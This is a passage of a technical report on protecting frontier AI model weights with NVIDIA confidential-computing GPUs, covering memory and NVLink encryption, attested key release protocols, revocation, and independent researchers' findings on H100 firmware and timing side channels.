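For larger models, NVIDIA added a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns eight Hopper GPUs and the four switches between them to one confidential virtual machine. According to NVIDIA's announcement, attestation in this mode covers the switches as well as the GPUs. The example model would need the H200, a Hopper GPU with more memory, because eight H100s would have no room left for intermediate results.

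Protected PCIe mode leaves one connection unencrypted. The GPUs exchange data in plaintext over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs. An answer in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that an attacker with physical access could intercept this traffic and describes the design as an explicit trade-off between performance and security. It adds that the attacker would need a protocol analyser for a proprietary link and would probably have to modify the circuit board, which might disturb the signal enough for the user to notice.

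The gap matters more for users' data than for the weights. When eight GPUs share a model in the usual way, each keeps its own 80 GB of the weights and sends the others intermediate results, which can reveal a lot about the users' text. These results also depend on the weights, so an eavesdropper who recorded enough of them might reconstruct some of the weights, but that is much harder than copying a file. Some inference systems do move weights between GPUs, for example to balance the load among a model's experts, and those weights would cross the link in plaintext.

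Blackwell closes this gap with encryption hardware for NVLink that runs at close to the link's full speed, according to *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, another thread on the forum. In August 2025, the white paper listed a mode with up to eight Blackwell GPUs as supported, but that month's release notes still limited each virtual machine to one GPU and described the limit as temporary. A forum user later confirmed that eight B200 GPUs were working with encrypted NVLink under a newer driver. The cloud company Corvex (2026) announced a production deployment in March 2026, and by July NVIDIA listed encrypted NVLink for both the B200 and the B300.

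Eight GPUs are no longer enough for every model. Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights would take up 175 GB on each of eight GPUs, before counting any intermediate results. NVIDIA's next-generation Vera Rubin NVL72 combines 72 GPUs and 36 main processors in one rack, which NVIDIA describes as a single security domain. VentureBeat reported after the system's announcement in January 2026 that it encrypts every bus between these parts.

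| Arrangement | GPUs protected together | Processor to GPU | GPU to GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | 1 | Encrypted, through a staging buffer | Not available |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8 | Encrypted, through a staging buffer | Plaintext |
| Blackwell B200 and B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted, through a staging buffer or, with compatible parts, TDISP and IDE | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted | Encrypted |

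A protected rack has many more parts to check. In a talk at CC Summit (2026), an industry conference, NVIDIA said that it was working on the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one trusted system. Cloud customers may also have to wait for the new generation's confidential computing. In October 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave said that it "intends" to offer it, including on a smaller eight-GPU Rubin system due by the end of the year.

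CoreWeave plans to begin with bare metal, servers that a customer rents whole, without the provider's hypervisor. NVIDIA now offers Confidential Bare Metal alongside confidential virtual machines. With Confidential Bare Metal, the model's owner operates and verifies a dedicated machine, and the company that houses it stays outside the trusted boundary. This suits an AI developer that needs entire servers anyway. NVIDIA does not explain in its short product description how the loading sequence changes without a virtual machine.

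### Whether the GPU's memory is encrypted

After loading, the example model's weights are in HBM, the fast memory in the same package as the GPU chip. Published sources contradict each other on whether Blackwell encrypts the weights there.

NVIDIA says the HBM on its Hopper H100 GPU "is considered secure against everyday physical attack tools and is not encrypted". The chip computes on plaintext.

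Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) write in *Confidential LLM Inference*, a performance study from ETH Zurich, that Blackwell's B100 introduces HBM encryption. They cite no source for this and could not test it, because no cloud provider offered the chip in confidential mode at the time. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) also describes weights as encrypted the whole time they are in GPU memory, but only in its introduction.

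By contrast, *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way to disguise how weights are laid out in GPU memory, says that both Hopper and Blackwell hold data in HBM as plaintext, protected by access control. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models on confidential GPUs, also describes HBM as unencrypted. It lists only three things that the technology encrypts: the main processor's memory, PCIe traffic and, from Blackwell on, NVLink.

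The most useful evidence is NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, which have separate entries for two Blackwell products. The entry for the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition specifies that traffic between the GPU and its external memory is encrypted. The entry for the B200 is almost identical but lacks that sentence. The RTX PRO 6000 does not use HBM. Its memory chips are on the circuit board outside the GPU's package, where someone could more easily attach a probe to the connections.

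The claim that Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory is therefore true of the RTX PRO 6000, but NVIDIA has not said this about the B200's HBM in its release notes, white paper or July 2026 post. The B200 and B300 most likely hold weights in plaintext behind a firewall, as Hopper does, but NVIDIA has not ruled out HBM encryption on these chips as plainly as it did for the H100.

Loose wording in NVIDIA's material probably adds to the confusion. Hopper's HBM is plaintext, but a white paper passage that includes Hopper mentions keys "used to encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories", which could easily suggest encrypted HBM. NVIDIA's product page describes one customer's weights as encrypted "throughout active inference", without naming the GPU. For Vera Rubin, the page says only that the system protects memory, so whether that generation encrypts HBM is an open question.

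*CloakLM* argues that encrypting HBM would slow every memory access too much. This may be right for chips that read their entire memory many times per second, but it cannot be a general rule, because the RTX PRO 6000 and modern server processors encrypt their memory.

Whether HBM is encrypted matters mainly for physical attacks. An attacker can't unplug HBM like a memory module, and would have to open the GPU's package without destroying it to tap the memory. Encryption would make even a successful tap useless. It would help much less against a flaw in the firewall, because the memory controller would probably decrypt the weights for any component that got permission to read them.

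### What NVIDIA promises to resist

Nertney and Mandakolathur list the threats that the confidential mode covers and those that it does not.

| Threat | Covered? | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Software attacks, such as a hypervisor reading memory | Yes | The processor's TEE and the GPU's firewall |
| Basic physical attacks, such as a probe on the PCIe connection | Yes | Encryption of traffic outside the chips |
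| A return to older, flawed software | Yes | Signed firmware, revocation and attestation |
| Cryptographic attacks | Yes | AES-GCM with changing IVs |
| Restoring or replaying old data | Yes | Message counters |
| Sophisticated physical attacks | No | None promised |
| Denial of service, such as cutting the power | No | None promised |

Leaving denial of service out of the threat model does little to weaken the secrecy of the owner's weights. An operator can always unplug a server, but the session keys are temporary and disappear when the GPU resets.

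The boundary between basic and sophisticated physical attacks is harder to find. NVIDIA's introduction to the H100 lists physical attacks as covered, without the word "basic". The white paper's one concrete test is that an interposer on the PCIe connection or on the main processor's memory must not be able to leak data or code. An interposer is a device that an attacker places in a connection, for example between a memory module and its socket, to observe or alter the traffic. Tapping Hopper's unencrypted NVLink would be a similar attack, so Protected PCIe presumably would not meet the same standard.

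NVIDIA's promise about main memory also depends on AMD or Intel, which design the encryption that protects the processor's memory. The example model's weights and data key are in use there during loading. ANSSI noted that AMD and Intel exclude physical attacks from their commitments, so NVIDIA's stated goal goes further than what the two companies promise.

The list also omits some threats that matter to the owner, such as bugs in the inference software and theft of NVIDIA's signing keys.

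### What vendor documents cannot establish

NVIDIA's documents do not reliably show what a customer can do with a particular server today. The August 2025 white paper said customers could use eight Blackwell GPUs together, but the release notes said they could not. An owner who relied on the white paper alone would have found the feature missing. Release notes are the better guide to what works, since they also list failures.

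Both the white paper and the release notes end with a legal notice that disclaims any warranty, and the release notes add that NVIDIA does not necessarily test every parameter of each product. Such notices are routine in the chip industry and do not suggest a particular flaw, but a customer who loses a model will find it hard to hold NVIDIA to the wording of a white paper.

Attestation cannot fill this gap either, because most of what it relies on also comes from NVIDIA. The company makes the GPU, installs its key, signs its firmware, publishes the reference measurements and keeps the list of revoked certificates. An owner can check a GPU's measurements independently, but only against NVIDIA's values. A successful result shows that a genuine GPU reports the expected firmware and settings, but the measurements will still match if that firmware has a bug that opens the firewall under unusual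 conditions.

To find such a mistake, someone outside NVIDIA would have to examine the firmware and test the hardware. The white paper doesn't cover certifications or the details of its cryptographic standards, and much of the design is proprietary. Researchers have started to reconstruct the design, as in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), but few specifications are public, so they often have to work out what the GPU is supposed to do before they can test whether it does.

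## Protocol designs: releasing a model's key only to verified hardware

An HSM alone cannot distinguish an intruder on an approved server from a legitimate program. Attested key release places a key broker between the HSM and the server. The HSM still protects the example model's data key, but the broker releases the key to the server only after the server's hardware passes attestation.

Without attestation, the model's owner would have to trust the operator. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's protected virtual machines, a dishonest operator could run the workload unencrypted while claiming otherwise, alter the code before loading it, or start a different program that imitates the right one.

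NVIDIA's documentation page *Attestation* describes Trustee, an open-source broker that combines three services. The Key Broker Service receives requests and releases secrets. The Attestation Service checks the hardware's evidence against known-good measurements, which the Reference Value Provider Service stores. By default, Trustee refuses any client that has not presented valid evidence.

The broker becomes a target because it handles keys that would otherwise stay inside the HSM. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, which describes the company's own system, puts the broker in a confidential virtual machine too.

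### A fresh challenge and a signed answer

The exchange starts when a program in the confidential virtual machine asks for the data key. The broker replies with a nonce, a random number used only once, which the hardware must include in its signed report. Without the nonce, an operator could record a report from a correctly configured server, install modified software, and replay the old report with its still-valid signature whenever the broker asked for evidence.

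The program also creates a pair of transport keys. Anyone can encrypt data with the public key, but decrypting it requires the private key, which stays in the virtual machine's memory. The hardware's report has to cover both the public key and the nonce.

Both fit into a small field that the processor copies into its report. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026), a design for parties that distrust each other, computes one hash of the nonce and another of a public key, then joins them:

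report data = SHA-256(nonce) ‖ SHA-256(public key)

Each hash is 32 bytes long, so the result takes up 64 bytes. That design uses AMD processors, but Intel's TDX reports also have a 64-byte field for such data, according to *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA.

Suppose the operator, who controls the network, intercepts the answer and replaces the virtual machine's public key with one of its own. The broker hashes the key it received, finds that the hash doesn't match the one in the signed report, and refuses to release the data key. If the broker accepted a public key that the signed report didn't cover, all its other checks would succeed and it would encrypt the data key for the operator.

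### Checking the evidence

The broker, or a verifier working for it, now has to check each signature. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, describes this process for the GPU. The chip derives its attestation key by mixing a fused secret with measurements of its firmware. The verifier follows the chain of certificates for that key, checks that NVIDIA has not revoked any of them, and only then asks the GPU for its report. It compares every measurement in the report with a list of allowed values, which the study calls the golden list, and the check fails if any measurement does not match.

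Revocation checks are vulnerable to replay attacks, just as reports are. An operator with a compromised chip could save a "good" answer from before the manufacturer revoked the certificate and present it later. The verifier therefore sends a nonce with this query too, and NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which documents the company's attestation results, includes a field showing whether the response contained the nonce. The possible answers are "good", "revoked" and "unknown". The owner has to decide what happens when the answer is "unknown", perhaps because the manufacturer's server is down. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* calls for systems that "fail closed", meaning they withhold the key when evidence, reference values or policy do not match.

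Reference measurements need ongoing maintenance. Each time the approved software changes, someone has to register the new hash before servers restart with the new version. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* makes registering the hash of the virtual machine's system image a precondition for releasing keys in production. Someone also has to delete old hashes, because if the hash of a version with a known flaw stays on the list, an operator can start that version and still obtain the key.

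The policy then turns these results into a decision, and a careless policy can undo the earlier checks. Kostal and colleagues include a sample result with the positive overall verdict "affirming", even though it lists the processor's security version as "OutOfDate" and cites two Intel security advisories as the reason. It also lists the GPU's fuses and part of its firmware as "unmatched", meaning the verifier found no reference values for them. The data are illustrative, but the format allows this combination. A broker that read only the overall verdict would release the example model's key to a processor without the latest security fixes.

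If the policy permits the release, the broker encrypts the data key with the transport key and sends it. The virtual machine decrypts the data key in its private memory and begins to load the weights.

### One machine, several programs

A correct report may not identify the program requesting the key. *C8s* (2026) describes Confidential AI's system, which runs all of a server's programs inside one confidential virtual machine. The hardware measures what the machine loads at launch, so two programs that start later share the same report. If the broker relied on that report alone, any program on the machine could fetch the example model's key, including one a rogue developer wrote to copy the weights.

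Confidential AI solves this by adding the identity of the running program to the evidence. That identity has to come from the approved software inside the virtual machine rather than from the software that schedules the programs, because the operator controls the scheduling software.

### Tying the GPUs to the virtual machine

For the example model, the broker needs evidence from the main processor and from eight GPUs. Checking the reports separately leaves a gap.

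Suppose an operator starts the approved virtual machine on server A, whose GPUs have confidential mode switched off. The operator forwards the broker's nonce to server B, whose GPUs are in the correct mode, collects genuine GPU reports there, and submits them with a genuine processor report from server A. Every signature is valid and every report contains the current nonce, so the broker sends the key to server A. Unless the software on server A detects the problem, it loads the weights into GPU memory that the operator can read.

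*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) presents a way to prevent this. Software in the virtual machine collects the GPU evidence and places it, along with details of the server, in the user-data field of the processor's report. The field is only 64 bytes long, so in practice it has to hold a hash of the evidence. Once the processor has signed the report, the operator cannot substitute another GPU's evidence.

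Nesting does not prove where the GPU evidence came from, because the operator could relay the request to server B before the processor signs. The software in the virtual machine therefore has to attest the same GPU with which it has set up its encrypted session. If the operator relayed that whole session to server B, they could not read the weights passing through it, and the weights would end up in the protected memory of a genuine GPU.

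That check is only as good as the processor's protected environment, so Intel recommends attesting the processor together with the GPU.

The industry has not yet agreed on how to express this connection. Under the draft by Kostal and colleagues, written for Microsoft's Azure cloud, a broker releases secrets only when a verifier has shown that the processor, virtual machine and GPUs belong together. The verifier's result can include a field for this, with the values "true", "false" and "unknown", but the field is optional. A cautious broker would withhold the secrets if the field is missing.

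The draft also assumes that the hardware stays the same after the check. The result describes the machine only as it was when the verifier collected the evidence, so the operator's system must block anyone from attaching another GPU later. In the sample, the result remains valid for eight hours, so a broker that accepted it near the end of that period would be relying on evidence that was hours old.

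Kostal and colleagues also assume that GPUs do not share confidential data with one another over links such as NVLink. This assumption is a bigger problem for large models. The example model's GPUs exchange intermediate results for every token, so the draft's trust model, as written, does not cover that model.

Two related drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, address other parts of the problem. *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) defines a common format for a device such as a GPU to prove its identity, firmware and configuration. *Composite Platform Attestation* (IETF, September 2026) defines a signed envelope for evidence from several devices. Such drafts expire after six months unless their writers renew them, so a product built on one may have to change.

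### NVIDIA's design for a customer's own data centre

NVIDIA has published a reference architecture for companies that want to run someone else's proprietary model on their own servers. According to the design's *Introduction*, the model provider keeps control of the weights, and the customer controls the inputs, the outputs and what the system may log.

The customer manages the servers with Kubernetes, widely used software that groups programs into units called pods and decides which machines run them. Because the customer controls Kubernetes, the model provider cannot rely on it to protect the weights. Another piece of software, Kata Containers, therefore runs each pod in its own small confidential virtual machine. This also means that each attestation report covers only one pod.

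NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes twelve steps, half of which happen before any server requests a key. The model provider signs the software that will run the model, encrypts the weights and writes the release policy. The customer's platform team and the supplier of the confidential-computing software register the reference measurements. Kubernetes then selects a suitable server, and Kata starts the virtual machine.

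An agent inside the virtual machine gets the nonce and gathers evidence about the processor, the GPU, the guest system, the workload and the rules governing it. According to NVIDIA's *Early Access* guide to this software, the agent also switches the GPU to the "Ready" state as part of attestation. If everything matches, the broker sends the key over a secure channel, the workload reads the weights in protected memory, and the service starts accepting the customer's traffic.

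The registration step needs care because the platform team, which helps supply the reference values, works for the party the model provider distrusts. If the release policy accepted any registered value, the team could register the hash of a modified system image, and the broker would give the key to the modified system. The provider can prevent this by naming the approved values in its own policy or by accepting only values it has signed.

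NVIDIA has a related design for ordinary confidential virtual machines without Kubernetes. In that version of NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model provider loads its keys and release policy into a key management service on the customer's premises. This would let the model restart even when the internet connection is down. But because the keys are stored on the customer's premises, the provider has to make sure the customer's administrators cannot change the policy. An HSM with separate administrator roles could enforce that.

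NVIDIA has tested a version of this design in which services from the security company Fortanix handle attestation and key release. The servers combined AMD's SEV-SNP with RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*. The test is evidence that the parts work together on real hardware, but a provider would more likely run a frontier model on B200s, which use HBM, unlike the GPUs tested.

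A customer who wants to build the broker gets less help. NVIDIA treats production attestation as outside the scope of its Kubernetes documentation and refers readers to the open-source project behind Trustee. It does provide a short exercise that uses fake evidence on an ordinary Linux computer and succeeds when the broker returns "Access denied by policy", which confirms that the request reached the broker. NVIDIA's *Limitations and Open Questions* page, last updated in June 2026, has only one paragraph, which refers readers to a list of software restrictions. This is oddly brief, since a model provider considering the architecture would want to know what remains unsolved.

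### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that puts the release conditions in a signed file. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the standard is for model builders whose customers insist on running the model on infrastructure they control. The first release is a developer preview with a specification, a Python toolkit and a set of tests.

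Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, describes the manifest in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The manifest identifies the weights, lists the approved measurements of the software that serves them, and specifies what hardware evidence the broker must demand. The builder and a custodian, who runs the key-release service, both sign it. This addresses the problem of who supplies the reference measurements, because neither the customer nor the custodian can add one without the builder's signature.

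Valid signatures are not enough, since anyone can write a manifest and sign it with their own keys. The broker therefore stores the identity of the manifest it has accepted in advance, and does not let the requesting server choose another. It then issues a single-use challenge, checks the processor's evidence (and the GPU's, if the policy requires it), and encrypts the model's key to a transport key named in the evidence.

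Siddique ran the public example with two requests, using the same manifest for both. The broker released the key for the request containing the approved measurement. It refused the other request, which contained the measurement of a modified version of the serving software, because that measurement was not on the accepted list.

The public demonstration uses no protected hardware for either request and loads no weights. As Pogorelec points out, it runs the broker and the workload in a single ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder for the key. It shows that the broker's decision logic works for these two inputs, and anyone can repeat it on a laptop.

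The test suite has the same limit. Its 91 conformance checks are split across four levels (32, 37, 12 and 10) and cover areas such as manifest signatures, the release decision and custody while the model runs. They use made-up certificate roots instead of real chip manufacturers' roots and do not cryptographically verify GPU evidence. A developer can use them to test whether a new broker follows the specification, but not whether it would reject a forged GPU report.

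OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in the Azure and Google clouds. This is better evidence than the demonstration, though it comes from the company that designed the standard. Two independent builds of the toolkit also produced identical output across 5,948 files. Reproducible builds let users confirm that the distributed software matches the published code, which matters for a program that controls who gets the key.

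### When the cloud's key service does the checking

Cloud companies can merge the broker with the service that holds the key. LayerV's *Advanced* installation guide for its networking software describes an optional setup like this on AWS and Google Cloud. The server's disk holds only a sealed copy of a private key. The cloud's key management service releases the key only to an approved workload in AWS's Nitro environment or Google's Confidential Space. The decrypted settings exist only while the program runs.

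The main attraction of this arrangement for a model's owner is that no one has to build and guard a separate broker, because the key service itself can reject requests from unapproved software.

The drawback is that a single company then runs the servers, checks the evidence and holds the key. The arrangement still protects the weights from the cloud's other customers and from intruders, and it may limit what individual employees can do. But an owner who distrusts the cloud company itself gains little, and would do better to keep the key with a broker that the company doesn't run. NVIDIA's architecture and the Weight Custody Manifest both allow this.

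### Withdrawing access

Revocation covers several actions. A chip manufacturer can revoke the certificate of a compromised processor, and a model's owner can remove a software version from the approved list or tell the broker to stop serving a customer. These actions stop future releases of the key but do not recall weights that a server has already decrypted.

Suppose the example model's owner finds a serious bug in the approved inference software on Tuesday and removes the software's measurement from the list. A server that started on Monday still has the data key and all 640 GB of weights in its GPUs. It does not need to contact the broker again until it restarts.

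The Weight Custody Manifest is designed to shorten this period by making authorisation temporary. The protected software must renew it at set intervals and, if a renewal fails, stop serving the model and wipe the key. With a one-hour interval, normal use could continue for only about an hour after authorisation is withdrawn. But a broker failure lasting longer than an hour would shut down every server that depends on that broker, so owners have to balance control against reliability.

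Siddique cautions that developers still have to connect this rule to the software that runs the model and find a suitable time source. If the operator could set back the clock, the deadline might never arrive. He also notes that a change of state in a Python program does not prove that the key has been erased from memory. Erasing the key would still leave the decrypted weights in the GPUs, so the software has to erase those separately.

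Renewal works well against a customer whose contract has ended but who has not broken into the protected environment. It does not stop a thief who has already copied the weights, because the copy runs without the renewal code.

### Signature keys that nobody can replace

Every step also relies on signatures that an attacker cannot forge. In December 2026 The Record reported, in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, that unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use had led US officials to urge a faster switch to post-quantum cryptography, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Executive orders of June 2026 had already directed US federal systems to make that switch, as TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, noted.

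Outsiders cannot tell whether the new discoveries affect attestation. But the GPU key in the sample from Kostal and colleagues uses P-384, an elliptic-curve scheme that a sufficiently large quantum computer could break. Unlike a website's key, which can be replaced in minutes, a signing key fused into a GPU stays there for the life of the chip. If attackers could calculate private keys from public ones, revoking individual certificates would not help. New firmware might be able to create a post-quantum key, but the manufacturer would need a safe way to confirm which chip it belonged to. If the hardware could not support that, the owner would have to replace the GPU.

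The transport key in the same sample is an RSA key, which a large quantum computer could also break. Someone who recorded the encrypted data key today and kept a copy of the encrypted weights could then decrypt the model years later, without forging anything.

### Assumptions outside the exchange

A broker can verify that approved software requested the key, but the approval itself may have been a mistake. As Siddique puts it, an attested application "with an approved export function still has that function". If the example model's inference software includes a debugging command that saves the weights to disk, its measurement will still match the list, so someone has to review the code before adding its hash.

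Even flawless software still has to send answers to customers. IETF's *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), a draft from September, warns that protecting a model takes more than protecting its weight files, because repeated, detailed outputs can be valuable too. A competitor can use them to train an imitation, though it will differ from the original and take computing time to make. No key broker can prevent this, since the customer has paid for the answers.

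The exchange also cannot detect that a signing key has been stolen from genuine hardware because, as Pogorelec notes, a valid signature looks the same whether the authorised chip or a thief produced it. The fresh challenge does not help, since a thief with the right keys could answer it from an ordinary computer.

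## Independent inspection: what researchers found inside NVIDIA's closed design

Customers can switch on an H100's confidential mode with a single command and run their existing AI software unchanged. Finding out what that command does is much harder, because the only part of the system with public source code is the kernel driver, which runs in the core of the virtual machine's operating system.

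Eight researchers from IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed as much of the rest as they could on H100 GPUs. They released their results in 2025 as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* and presented a revised version, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, at MLSys 2026, a conference on machine learning and computer systems.

### From the open driver to the closed firmware

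The researchers began with NVIDIA's patents, talks and forum answers. They then modified the open driver to log the commands it sent to the GPU and the GPU's replies. The log contained only numeric codes, so they made it readable using the names of 1,588 command types included in NVIDIA's software development kit.

Applications reach the GPU through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running general calculations on its chips, and much of CUDA is closed. But CUDA calls the OpenSSL library for encryption, so the researchers substituted their own version of OpenSSL and recorded every call. They also acted as a dishonest operator, using the hypervisor to read the memory that the virtual machine shares with the GPU.

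The researchers could not determine which part of the GPU signs attestation reports. NVIDIA's patents describe a security processor called SEC2 as the signer, but a 2023 NVIDIA talk suggests that a different processor does it. This makes no practical difference to a model's owner, who has to trust both processors anyway. The researchers also had to guess how the GPU checks SEC2's firmware at startup, which matters more because SEC2 erases memory and verifies commands.

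### The 1,042 registers outside the firewall

To test the GPU's firewall, the researchers wrote a program that reads the whole 16 MB space of control registers 4 bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. They ran it on two H100s, one in normal mode and one in confidential mode.

In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads (about 333,000 locations) returned a non-zero value and 80.25% returned an error. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned an error and 0.02% (1,042 locations) returned a non-zero value.

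This is good evidence that the firewall does roughly what NVIDIA describes, but weaker evidence that the remaining 1,042 locations are harmless, because NVIDIA does not publish what most registers do. The researchers asked the company to explain what those locations are for and why the host needs them. The scan only read from the registers, so it could not show which ones a host can still write to. A location that returned zero may be protected, unused or actually contain zero.

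### Six routes between the virtual machine and the GPU

The researchers identified six routes by which data crosses between the virtual machine and the GPU, all through the staging buffer or other memory that the host can read. To protect these routes, the driver and the GPU derive 44 keys from the secret they agree on at startup, with separate keys for different engines, directions and levels of privilege. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), an evaluation by the Greek security company CENSUS, also found 44 keys in use. The matching count is reassuring, though both teams studied the same NVIDIA driver.

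| Route | What it carries | Protection | What the host can still see or alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Setup and management commands | Encrypted contents | Addresses, headers and queue positions; it can alter the positions |
| Transfers with the control processor | Small pieces of data, up to 4,096 bytes in the test | Encrypted contents | How long each transfer takes |
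| Memory faults | Reports of invalid memory accesses | Encrypted contents | A counter that moves when a report arrives |
| Unified memory | Commands that move data and map addresses | Signed setup commands, then encrypted commands | The setup commands; it can alter that queue's pointers and signals |
| Memory scrubbing | Commands to erase freed GPU memory | Signed commands | The commands; it can alter the completion signals |
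| CUDA | Weights, users' data and GPU programs | Probably encryption | Unknown |

The commands to the control processor leak the most. They wait in a queue in shared memory, and a table lists the address of every part of the queue. The host can find this table among hundreds of gigabytes of memory because the table's first entry is its own address. The host checks the first value in each 4,096-byte page until one matches the page's address. In the researchers' example, the page at address 16921e000 begins with the number 16921e000.

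The host can follow the addresses in the table to the queue and read the unencrypted header of each command. A command too long for one slot in the queue records how many slots it occupies, and the researchers say this number reveals the type of command with high accuracy. The host could then work out roughly what the driver is doing, such as setting up memory for a new model, but not what the model contains.

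The host can also change the queue's position markers, which might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. The researchers present this as a risk, not an attack they carried out. They recommend that NVIDIA encrypt the headers and markers too.

The researchers judged such tampering more serious in the revised version of their study. In unified memory, which gives the processor and GPU a common set of addresses, a host can redirect the setup queue to its own commands. SEC2 would reject these commands because they lack a valid signature. In 2025 the researchers classed this as denial of service, which confidential computing does not try to prevent. In the revision they say it exposes information and partly undermines the integrity of the computation.

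Memory scrubbing has a similar weakness. SEC2 can decrypt data but cannot encrypt it, so it sends its "finished" signals to the driver unprotected. A host that blocked an erase command and forged the signal might cause the driver to treat memory as erased when it still held old weights. The researchers do not describe such an attack, and the weights would still be behind the firewall.

### What timing can reveal

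The researchers timed 4,394 transfers (453 reads and 3,941 writes) between the driver and the control processor over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, because most of it was the fixed time needed to send a command. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so a host watching the queue could tell large transfers from small ones. To prevent this, the researchers suggest making every transfer take the same time or adding random delays.

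These transfers could not have included a large model's weights, because even at 4,096 bytes each, they would have totaled only 18 MB. The experiment shows that timing depends on size, but the researchers did not recover any secret from it.

In a newer experiment, *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) show that an attacker can learn about another customer's GPU activity from timing alone. The attacker rents one GPU in a server while the other customer runs a language model on a second GPU, and repeatedly times reads from its own area of the server's main memory. These reads slow down when the other GPU transfers data to or from many pages of main memory, because both GPUs share a memory controller.

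The length of the slowdown let the attacker rank the model's answers by length almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99). When a model's refusals were shorter than its other answers, the attacker could also tell whether it had refused, with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.955 (guessing would score 0.5). But the attack needs a model that steadily writes data to main memory. It failed on about a third of fresh runs, and a production serving system with bursts of traffic did not leak enough to measure.

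Song and colleagues studied ordinary shared servers, and it is hard to predict how confidential mode would change the result. Encryption does not hide how many pages a transfer touches, but confidential transfers go through a staging buffer, and the signal might shrink or disappear if the driver keeps reusing a small one. The attack reveals information about users' conversations, not about the weights. The example model also fills all eight GPUs in a typical server, so a neighbour could not rent one, although the operator could still take measurements from the main processor.

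### The route that carries the weights

The researchers had the least insight into CUDA, the most important route for the example model. Their test program allocated GPU memory, copied data to the GPU and started a calculation. Using the substituted OpenSSL library, they saw that CUDA used keys belonging to the GPU's copy engines, which fits NVIDIA's account of how weights reach the GPU.

To start a calculation, CUDA sends the GPU more than the weights and the program. It also sends arguments such as memory addresses and dimensions, a description of how to divide the work, and queues of commands. Because the closed part of CUDA handles nearly all of this, the researchers could explain what NVIDIA ought to encrypt and suggest how, but they could not confirm that it encrypts everything. If it leaves the dimensions visible, for example, a host might learn the shapes of a model's layers.

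The researchers did not extract any weights or session keys. They sum up the design in their slides by saying that it "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". That is a fairly good result for an owner worried only about theft of the weights, but less reassuring for a company whose customers expect nobody to know when or how much they use a model.

### Joining the processor's proof to the GPU's

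In April 2025, CENSUS used early-access servers on Google Cloud to test whether a customer could verify a processor with Intel's TDX and an H100 together. Intel's attestation service had a composite method for this, but compatibility problems stopped it from working on Google's cloud, so CENSUS had to connect the two proofs itself.

A custom program running inside the confidential virtual machine created a new certificate. The processor's signed report included a hash of that certificate along with the client's nonce. After checking the report, the client opened an encrypted connection to the program and confirmed that the program was using the same certificate. The program then checked that the GPU was in the full confidential mode, ran the GPU's attestation and sent the result over that connection.

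So the two proofs can be joined, but the client has to trust the program that joins them. That program also chose the nonce for the GPU's report, so the client had to rely on it to make sure the report was fresh. The processor's measurements must therefore cover the program as well as the operating system.

NVIDIA's driver also needs to be checked. CENSUS points out that the GPU's report covers the firmware the driver loads but not the driver, and a malicious driver could interfere with the encrypted session from the start. The owner can prevent this with existing Linux features that check files on the disk against known hashes, as long as the processor's report covers those checks too.

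Intel (2026) now offers an improved composite method, which issues one token for a TDX virtual machine and up to eight H100 or B200 GPUs. It works on customers' own hardware and on "certain" clouds. Intel's client software collects evidence from the processor and the GPUs separately. Intel's service checks the processor evidence, normally sends the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service, and puts both results in the token. This is more convenient than CENSUS's method, but a shared token does not by itself tie the GPUs to that virtual machine. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel issues no token unless the customer has set up a local check of the GPU evidence.

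### Firmware that outsiders cannot check

Outsiders can match published source code to an attested hash if the code always compiles to exactly the same file. CENSUS compiled the published source of the Intel program that signs TDX reports and got the expected hash.

CENSUS could not reproduce the TDX module, the Intel software that isolates confidential virtual machines from the hypervisor. Intel had no process for reproducing it at the time, so CENSUS could not check the module's hash against source code. For the first firmware to run inside the virtual machine, Google provided a signed copy and a tool for checking its measurement, but no source code.

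NVIDIA's GPU firmware is also closed, so the owner of the example model would have to trust unseen code from three companies. Skilled researchers can analyse compiled firmware without its source, but this is slow, and they would have to repeat much of the work after a major update.

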